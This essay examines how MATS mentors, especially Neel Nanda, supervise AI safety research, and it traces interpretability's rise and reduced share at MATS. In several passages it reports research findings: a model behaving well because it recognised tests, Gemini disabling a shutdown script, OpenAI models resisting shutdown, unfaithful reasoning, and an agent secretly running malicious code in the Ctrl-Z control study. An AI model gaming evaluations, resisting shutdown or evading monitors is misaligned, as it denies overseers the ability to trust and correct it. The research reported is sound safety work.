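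The team learned more when they tested SAEs on practical tasks. A classifier built from a few SAE features generally handled unfamiliar data no better than one built directly on the activations, though the team had expected it to. SAEs also did poorly at making a model forget selected knowledge. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as steering vectors and linear probes usually worked better, though another group found that SAE features made better detectors of personal information, except on English-only data. SAEs were most useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, researchers used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and to help discover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model.

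Nanda called small refinements to SAEs a fad, but he still encouraged people to use SAEs as a tool in larger investigations or to try substantially different ways of breaking activations into features. His team thought SAEs had some use, but lowered the priority of SAE research because the technique didn't justify the field's investment.

The wave met only half of the definition of decomposability, because people finished their projects independently but many of the results didn't add up to an answer on whether SAEs could make models understandable. The shared score probably caused this more than the number of people did. Hundreds of researchers could also have tested SAEs on practical tasks in parallel, and the field would have discovered the limits of SAEs sooner. A mentor with many scholars has to choose a good measure early, because every project that uses a poor one repeats the mistake.

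### The pragmatic turn

By late 2025, Nanda thought the ambition of complete reverse-engineering was "probably dead", in Wiblin's summary. Nanda's team think that networks have some legible structure, which drives their most important behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made good progress on the legible part but little on the tail. Training a larger SAE, for instance, reveals new concepts in what a smaller one had left as error. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the more basic doubt that there may be no explanation of a terabyte-sized model short enough for a person to grasp.

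Nanda and his colleagues called on more researchers, in universities as well as companies, to work directly on problems that stand between today's AI and a safe outcome. They recommend that a project have a distant goal, which they call a North Star, and a proxy task that measures progress toward it on a current model. They advise researchers who start from curiosity to look for a proxy task after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and normally to drop the idea if there isn't one.

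Their main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. The method uses the same arithmetic as the happiness vector, and it worked better than SAEs on this problem.

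In another case, Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, it always complied. They never needed to look at its activations. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, which he called simple and boring, and that he wanted a range of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

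Pragmatic projects are easy to divide in some ways, because each has its own measure of success, most use simple methods, and a scholar can finish one without a theory of the whole network. Nanda's team argue that such projects suit people outside the companies, since simple methods need less computing power. But the best problems tend to appear first in the newest models. Outsiders could not have done the work on Sonnet 4.5, because only Anthropic has the weights. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, but Nanda's team couldn't investigate because those models are closed.

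Critics fear that such projects will never add up to a scientific breakthrough. One commenter on the essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's practical benefits before inventing it, and having to consider only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. Another answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small steps. Nanda's team concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights and want part of the field to continue it, but they think too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. They also allow longer deadlines for slow work, such as designing new kinds of network, and are happy for someone to stay with one hard problem while trying a new approach every two weeks.

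That last concession partly answers the objection to short projects, since a researcher who tries ten approaches to one problem has still worked on it for 20 weeks. The objection still applies to slow approaches, which are the most likely to need many steps done in sequence.

### The defence of full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that complete understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao compares it to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, instead of adding print statements that each give a few clues. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

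Gao thinks the ambitious programme does have good feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by predicting its activations from the explanation alone, putting the predictions into the model and seeing whether the model still performs well. They can test a circuit by disrupting everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to strengthen them gradually. Gao recognises that few people want to write a paper about a circuit that passes a harder test, because it may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easy test. He would like the field to give more credit for rigour.

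As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with Redwood's circuit for the John and Mary task, which has 26 attention heads with 1,664 channels in total. His team trained new models to have simple internal connections, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day. Gao admits that the comparison somewhat favours his team, because Redwood explained an existing model while his team built models that were easier to explain.

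The ambitious programme has both serial and parallel parts. Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 and apply the lessons to building an interpretable GPT-2. Many people could work on the circuits of one model at once, but they couldn't start on the next model before learning from the first. The programme could therefore occupy many researchers without progressing much faster. For example, if each stage took a year that nobody could shorten, plus 60 person-months of divisible work, 30 people would finish it in 14 months and 60 people in 13.

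A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could reach the goal. To answer a question about a model with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. Models also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes even approximate answers hard to trust. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. But the commenter liked most of the research and thought much of it would still apply to very different AI systems.

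Another reader defended the programme by arguing that pragmatic methods, which use a signal from inside a model to correct its behaviour, may train the model to hide that signal. Deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause. This reader would call an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, a two-week test would reject some of the most worthwhile work.

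People continued with the ambitious programme in 2026. *AlgZoo*, a January post that links to Gao's essay, presented uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than GPT-2 Small. Researchers had not yet explained these tiny models, which supports Nanda's pessimism about large ones, though a newcomer can attempt such small, separate puzzles alone. A workshop on applying statistical physics to ambitious interpretability had taken place by June, which is close to the recruitment of physicists that Wentworth wanted.

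AI agents could change how much the divisible part of research matters. Epoch AI's essay gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of parallelization technology. If agents can run most of the separate experiments, the speed-up approaches Amdahl's limit of 1 / (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, even unlimited labour would finish the work only ten times as fast as one person, and almost all the remaining time would go to the serial steps. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could run hundreds of experiments but were bad at judging which ideas to pursue. If that remains true, a newcomer's ability to finish a small project will become less valuable, and mentors will have to spend more time teaching research taste.

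## Comparing mentors and research agendas

Mentors at MATS choose their own scholars, so nobody has tested Nanda's methods by randomly assigning people to streams. The next best evidence comes from comparing streams that share one thing, such as the mentor or the kind of problem, and differ in another. All of these comparisons are confounded by simultaneous changes in the applicants, the funding and the available AI models.

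### Nanda before and after his change of topic

From about mid-2024, Nanda worked less on circuits and SAEs. MATS describes his newer interests as "model biology", which studies a model's high-level properties, and applying interpretability to practical safety tasks such as monitoring. If his mentoring produced the earlier results, his scholars should have done about as well on the new problems. If those results depended on how easily work on circuits and SAEs can be divided among many people, he should have had to take on fewer scholars, or more of their projects should have failed.

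Nanda's stream shrank only slightly, from ten people in the research phase before the change to about eight after it. But size is a weak test because he and MATS set it before the research begins, so he could have kept taking eight people even if half of their papers had failed.

The papers are better evidence. The ten scholars from before the change included Andy Arditi, who led the work on refusal, and Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAELens and, according to MATS, now heads model transparency at the AI Security Institute. After the change, Anna Soligo and Edward Turner studied emergent misalignment using methods much like Arditi's.

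Other new projects didn't look inside models at all. One, which MATS lists among the papers from its winter 2025 round, is *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by the scholars Iván Arcuschin Moreno and Jett Janiak with Nanda, Conmy and two others. They asked language models questions in pairs, such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote plausible reasoning for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. The researchers needed only the models' written answers, so they had no use for TransformerLens or trained SAEs. The project succeeded without the shared software that was part of Nanda's method.

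Nanda wrote in 2025 that almost all the scholars in his recent rounds had a conference paper as joint first author. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* provides a rough baseline. It followed 36 scholars from all subjects who stayed on after the winter 2023–24 round. Three-quarters had published something (a paper, forum post or code), and 57% of those had a conference acceptance, which is about 43% of the group, or 15 people. The gap is large, but the survey took place only about five months after the extension, and some of the 36 worked on subjects where people rarely write for conferences. The group probably also included some of Nanda's own scholars.

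The change of topic did not visibly harm the stream, which counts against the idea that it depended on circuits and SAEs. It is much weaker evidence that the stream could do without divisible problems, because Nanda's pragmatic projects are also easy to divide. He picked the new subjects himself and presumably avoided any that he couldn't supervise in 90 minutes a week. Better language models and his own growing experience could also have hidden any harm from the change. He hasn't tried the harder test of supervising eight people on a theory that would need a year of work before anyone could check it.

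### Other interpretability mentors

If interpretability problems are easy enough for almost any competent mentor to assign, mentors who supervised differently from Nanda should also have trained good researchers and helped produce good papers.

In the winter of 2022–23, as Nanda was publishing his list of problems, Redwood Research ran a programme called REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. It lasted about a month and was mainly for junior researchers. Redwood describes projects modelled on its own studies of induction heads, the John and Mary task and a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Participants used Redwood's library for reading and changing activations, which allowed experiments that would have been "error-prone and painful" with other tools. Redwood reasoned that a large group of beginners could expect to find something new, because controlled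 experiments are unusually easy in this field and people still know very little about the structures inside networks.

Redwood does not seem to have published an evaluation of REMIX. Without a count of the participants, their papers and their later jobs, REMIX can't be used as evidence for either explanation. Even with those figures, it would be hard to compare with Nanda's mentoring, because both used common software and short projects, and the main difference was that REMIX lasted only a month.

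Lee Sharkey's stream is more informative. He mentored in at least three rounds of MATS, starting in winter 2022–23. In September 2023, the scholar Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, including Sharkey, released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on a language model's activations and used automated methods to score how well a person could interpret each feature. The SAE features scored higher than those from other methods. On the John and Mary task, the SAE features let the researchers locate the cause of the model's answer more precisely than earlier ways of splitting up its activations. The paper appeared in the same year as Anthropic's work on SAEs, and MATS still features it on its home page in 2026.

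Another mentor, Sharkey, ran a MATS stream that contributed early to the wave of research on SAEs. MATS hasn't said how many scholars he took or how often he met them, so it's impossible to tell how much his supervision differed from Nanda's. One very successful paper is also a poor guide to how a mentor's typical scholar did.

Evan Hubinger's stream has the most striking alumni. Hubinger, who is now at Anthropic, taught about deceptive AI and did not specialise in interpretability. Three of his former scholars nevertheless became important to the field:

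- Marius Hobbhahn went on to run Apollo Research, and says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.
- Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which studies how a network's internal structure develops during training.
- Nina Panickssery wrote a paper on steering Llama 2 that won an award at ACL, a leading language conference, in 2024. Its method is close to the happiness vector.

All three have since become mentors and appear on MATS's early list, published in 2025, of 46 confirmed mentors for the winter 2026 round. Conmy is the only mentor on the list who is readily identifiable as a former scholar of Nanda's. By this measure, Hubinger produced more successors than Nanda, although Nanda's stream was larger and much closer to mechanistic interpretability. However, Hubinger started earlier, so his scholars have had longer to become senior, and MATS chose their stories to advertise the programme.

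Hubinger may have supervised much as Nanda does, though, since his plan to see seven scholars every Friday would have given each of them about as little time. Light supervision was common. Rocket, Gil and colleagues surveyed the 60 scholars of that round for *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, and around half said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project. About a quarter had complete control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or were given one, and the rest were somewhere in between. Even so, 61% thought at least half of the programme's value had come from their mentor.

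Nanda therefore differs from these mentors more in his five-week trial and the number of people he takes than in his weekly meetings. The trial also makes other streams harder to use as comparisons. Conmy tells applicants that he will interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't take. According to MATS, Conmy holds a one-hour group meeting each week, adds unscheduled ones, and likes to be closely involved in projects. He finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to work fast. If his scholars do well, it may be partly because Nanda has already trained and tested them.

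### Large groups on other subjects

Ethan Perez, for whom MATS first tried out research managers, works on language model safety at Anthropic. Mentors like Perez should get good results from methods similar to Nanda's if those methods work on any subject, but his scholars should struggle to finish if the methods depend on the research problems in interpretability.

In MATS's summer 2026 round, Perez mentored in what the programme calls a "megastream", in which many mentors share one application. According to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere start by presenting projects they want done. Scholars try some of them for about a week and then submit their preferences. From the second week, each scholar has a project, and the person who proposed it becomes the primary mentor. Teams meet their mentors weekly, and some also meet every day without them. The mentors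 share software and often supervise projects together.

The megastream uses most of Nanda's method in some form, including ready-made problems, common tools, a short trial and light weekly supervision. The main difference is that its trial week helps scholars choose a project, whereas Nanda uses his sprint to choose scholars. The megastream also relies on many mentors instead of one. MATS reports that scholars who continue usually write a paper as first or joint first author, and that people often find long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. It gives no success rate and doesn't say how many scholars the megastream has or how many of them Perez supervises.

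Dan Valentine, a former scholar of Perez's who now works at Anthropic, wrote that Perez spent a lot of time discussing the research and gave great advice on direction. Nanda's scholars say similar things about him. But Valentine also valued Perez's help in getting access to more models and a large computing budget. An interpretability scholar working with a small open-weight model needs these less, so a mentor outside the big companies would find Perez's approach harder to copy than Nanda's.

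The research in such streams can be as easy to divide as interpretability. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, another megastream mentor, works on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Four scholars from the winter 2025 round wrote *Ctrl-Z* with him and three others. They collected 257 system administration tasks and had an AI agent try to secretly download and run malicious code while doing them. The best safeguard they tested regenerates a suspicious action several times and uses the extra samples to judge whether the agent is attempting an attack. It cut the rate of successful attacks from 58% to 7% and reduced a harmless agent's performance by 5%.

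Another team can design a different safeguard and test it on the same tasks without consulting anyone. Early SAE papers also compared their results on a shared score, but a safeguard's success against attacks is much closer to something a developer needs to know.

Research on how models behave, without looking inside them, has also taken in many newcomers. In the summer of 2023, a third of final projects at MATS involved evaluations of AI systems or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, compared with a fifth for mechanistic interpretability. This behavioural research produced the paper that first described emergent misalignment, which Daniel Tan, a scholar in the winter 2025 round, wrote with Owain Evans, a MATS mentor, and six others. MATS counts 127 citations for it and 121 for the paper on unfaithful reasoning. Nanda's scholars also got one of their best research problems from behavioural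 research.

Evaluations and control thus also had room for beginners, which weakens the claim that interpretability's problems were unusually easy to divide. Divisible problems may still matter, because both subjects, like interpretability, have quick experiments and clear measures. The success of the megastream suggests that Nanda's methods can spread to other subjects with these features.

The people differ as well as the subjects. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* examined which applicants the summer 2026 streams other than Nanda's wanted. For interpretability streams, the maths score had a coefficient of 1.16. This means that an applicant whose maths score was one standard deviation higher had

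e^1.16 ≈ 3.2

times the odds that at least one of those streams would want them, if their other scores were the same. For control and oversight, the corresponding figure is about 1.2. If interpretability scholars publish more, it may be partly because their mentors choose stronger mathematicians. The analysis needs some caution, because its written summary calls the effect of maths on control and oversight strongly negative, while its own table has a small positive number.

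### Theory streams

Theoretical research, such as agent foundations (the study of the mathematical and philosophical principles of agency), is likely to have problems that are hard to divide. If divisibility limits how many people a mentor can supervise, theory streams should stay small and finish fewer projects even under good mentors.

In the winter of 2023–24, only about five of the 63 MATS scholars (8%) worked on agent foundations, and about two (3%) worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee what a system will do. MATS does not seem to have published how many scholars John Wentworth or Vanessa Kosoy took on. Wentworth mentored from the summer of 2022 to the summer of 2023. Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, mentored that winter and in an earlier round.

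The evidence of what followed comes only from a few individual cases. Kosoy told Rocket and colleagues that someone from an earlier round had taken a job on her agenda and that her scholars had written several valuable posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for this research. A count of conference papers would not have included either result. One more full-time researcher may help a small theoretical agenda more than one more paper helps interpretability.

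Thomas Larsen studied with Wentworth in the summer of 2022 and then with Nate Soares. He estimates that MATS helped him learn about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have on his own. He continued his theoretical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but left to found an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy, and now works at the AI Futures Project.

Others also stopped their research. In the discussion below the winter retrospective, MATS's representative named five people whose "empirical agent foundations" research he would have liked to see continue at the institute. One of them, Peter Barnett, was by then exploring technical governance there with Lisa Thiergart, another former scholar. The institute was shifting its focus to governance at the time, and people can also leave a theory because they lack funding, so this doesn't show that the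 research had failed or that it was hard to divide.

Neither Wentworth nor Kosoy is on the early list of mentors for winter 2026. MATS doesn't explain their absence, and was still adding mentors to the list. The programme kept offering theory, however. In summer 2026, it offered an agent foundations stream with Abram Demski and a stream with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit looking for a theoretical way to explain how neural networks work.

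Both expect to spend more time on each scholar than Nanda does. By default, Demski meets every scholar alone for an hour a week and holds a two-hour meeting for the whole group. With *n* scholars this takes

*n* + 2 hours a week,

or 10 hours for eight people, compared with Nanda's 6. At ARC, each scholar gets at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours are not uncommon. Eight scholars would need 16 to 24 hours at the higher rate, though ARC has several mentors to share the work. ARC's goal is close to that of mechanistic interpretability, so its scholars' extra hours probably have more to do with the theoretical approach than with the subject. Scholars there also spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, which fits an agenda whose parts depend on each other.

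A shortage of suitable people could also keep theory small. Demski estimates that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. On an invented scale of 1 to 10, someone who scores 5 on both gets 25, while someone who scores 9 and 2 gets 18. If one applicant in ten is good enough at each skill, and the two skills are unrelated, only one in a hundred is good enough at both. A theory stream might therefore stay small even if its problems could be split among dozens of people.

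Hoogland's career suggests that theory can attract more people when it makes predictions about trained networks. He became interested in singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and in how models develop while they train. The agenda now called developmental interpretability emerged from two conferences he helped organise after MATS. By the winter of 2023–24, he and the mathematician Daniel Murfet were mentoring at MATS. Newcomers can measure something in a network as it trains without first having to extend the theory.

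The theory streams fit the view that problems that are hard to divide support fewer people, but they also differ from interpretability in money, applicants and mentors' time. MATS's own preferences also mattered. A reader of *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* worried that the programme favoured projects with clear feedback over more speculative and neglected ones. The reply was that MATS then focused mainly on "prosaic" alignment, meaning research on AI systems much like today's.

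### Interpretability's share of MATS

The number of people working on a subject at MATS depends on which mentors the programme accepts and how many places it gives them. Mechanistic interpretability rose from about 20% of scholars' work in the summer of 2023 to 37% of the talks in the following winter's round. Its problems can't have become that much easier to divide among researchers in half a year, but the mentors had changed. MATS had 15 mentors in the summer and 23 in the winter, of whom 16 were new.

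Interpretability of all kinds featured in 52% of the winter talks and took up the whole first day of the two-day symposium. By another count, 44% of scholars, or about 28 people, worked on interpretability. Nanda's ten would be more than a third of them. Even without his stream, about 18 of the other 53 scholars (34%) would have been working on it, compared with 11 on evaluations and 11 on oversight and control. Interpretability was therefore the most popular subject under the other mentors too. Nanda's supervision alone can't easily explain this, although his list and software had helped to make the subject popular.

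MATS then decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and support more work on evaluations, oversight and control. Rocket and colleagues explain that the organisers want to support a variety of approaches to AI safety because any one of them may fail. They also worried about steering the whole field by accident, since the programme had about 60 scholars when, by their estimate, there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers in the world.

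For the summer of 2024, MATS aimed to lower interpretability as a whole from 44% to 35% of scholars' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Because the programme was also growing to about 90 people, meeting these targets would have slowed interpretability's growth but still raised its number of scholars from about 28 to 32. Oversight and control would have more than doubled, from about 11 to 24. MATS made a further deliberate cut to interpretability for the winter of 2025, when it also introduced an independent advisory board to help choose mentors.

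When MATS set its targets for 2024, interpretability still attracted the most interest from both applicants and prospective mentors. A commenter who works in AI policy argued, in response to the winter retrospective, that the programme influences this interest, since MATS selects the mentors, who then attract and select people who share their interests. This seems right, and it means that a subject's popularity at MATS partly results from earlier decisions about mentors.

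MATS had too few mentors for governance research. It approached seven people in governance and strategy for the summer of 2023, and only one was interested. For the two rounds after the winter of 2023–24, it wrote to 25 and heard from seven who might mentor. MATS thought that similar programmes were already using most of the available people, and that its association with AI alignment might put others off. Many governance questions can be split into separate reports, but this did not help without people to supervise the work.

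MATS has since grown mainly by adding mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor in that round, about twice as many as the programme accepted. For the previous round, 87 people applied and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS had places for about 80.

| Round | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
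| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2025 | about 80 | about 40 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of scholars doubled in three years, while the number of mentors rose nearly sevenfold. Joint supervision, as in the megastream, exaggerates the fall in scholars per mentor in the last column, but the programme clearly did not grow by persuading more mentors to take large groups. Nanda's stream became more exceptional in size, even as its share of the programme's scholars shrank from 16% to about 7%. He had ten scholars in the winter of 2023–24, almost four times the average for a mentor, and eight in the summer of 2026 would be nearly seven times the average.

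MATS now has seven tracks. The empirical track includes interpretability, and the others cover theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding new organisations. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced the biosecurity and founding tracks, along with a third round each year. In summer 2026, most of the streams that took applicants from the empirical track fell into three groups.

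| Subject | Streams | Applicants | Wanted by at least one stream | Applicants per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) | 76 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) | 64 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) | 48 |

These figures exclude Nanda and three mentors who withdrew, and one stream is counted under both interpretability and control. With Nanda's stream included, interpretability had 9 of 35 empirical streams, about a quarter. It had the most applicants per stream and the lowest acceptance rate, so more people wanted to work on interpretability at MATS than the programme had room for.
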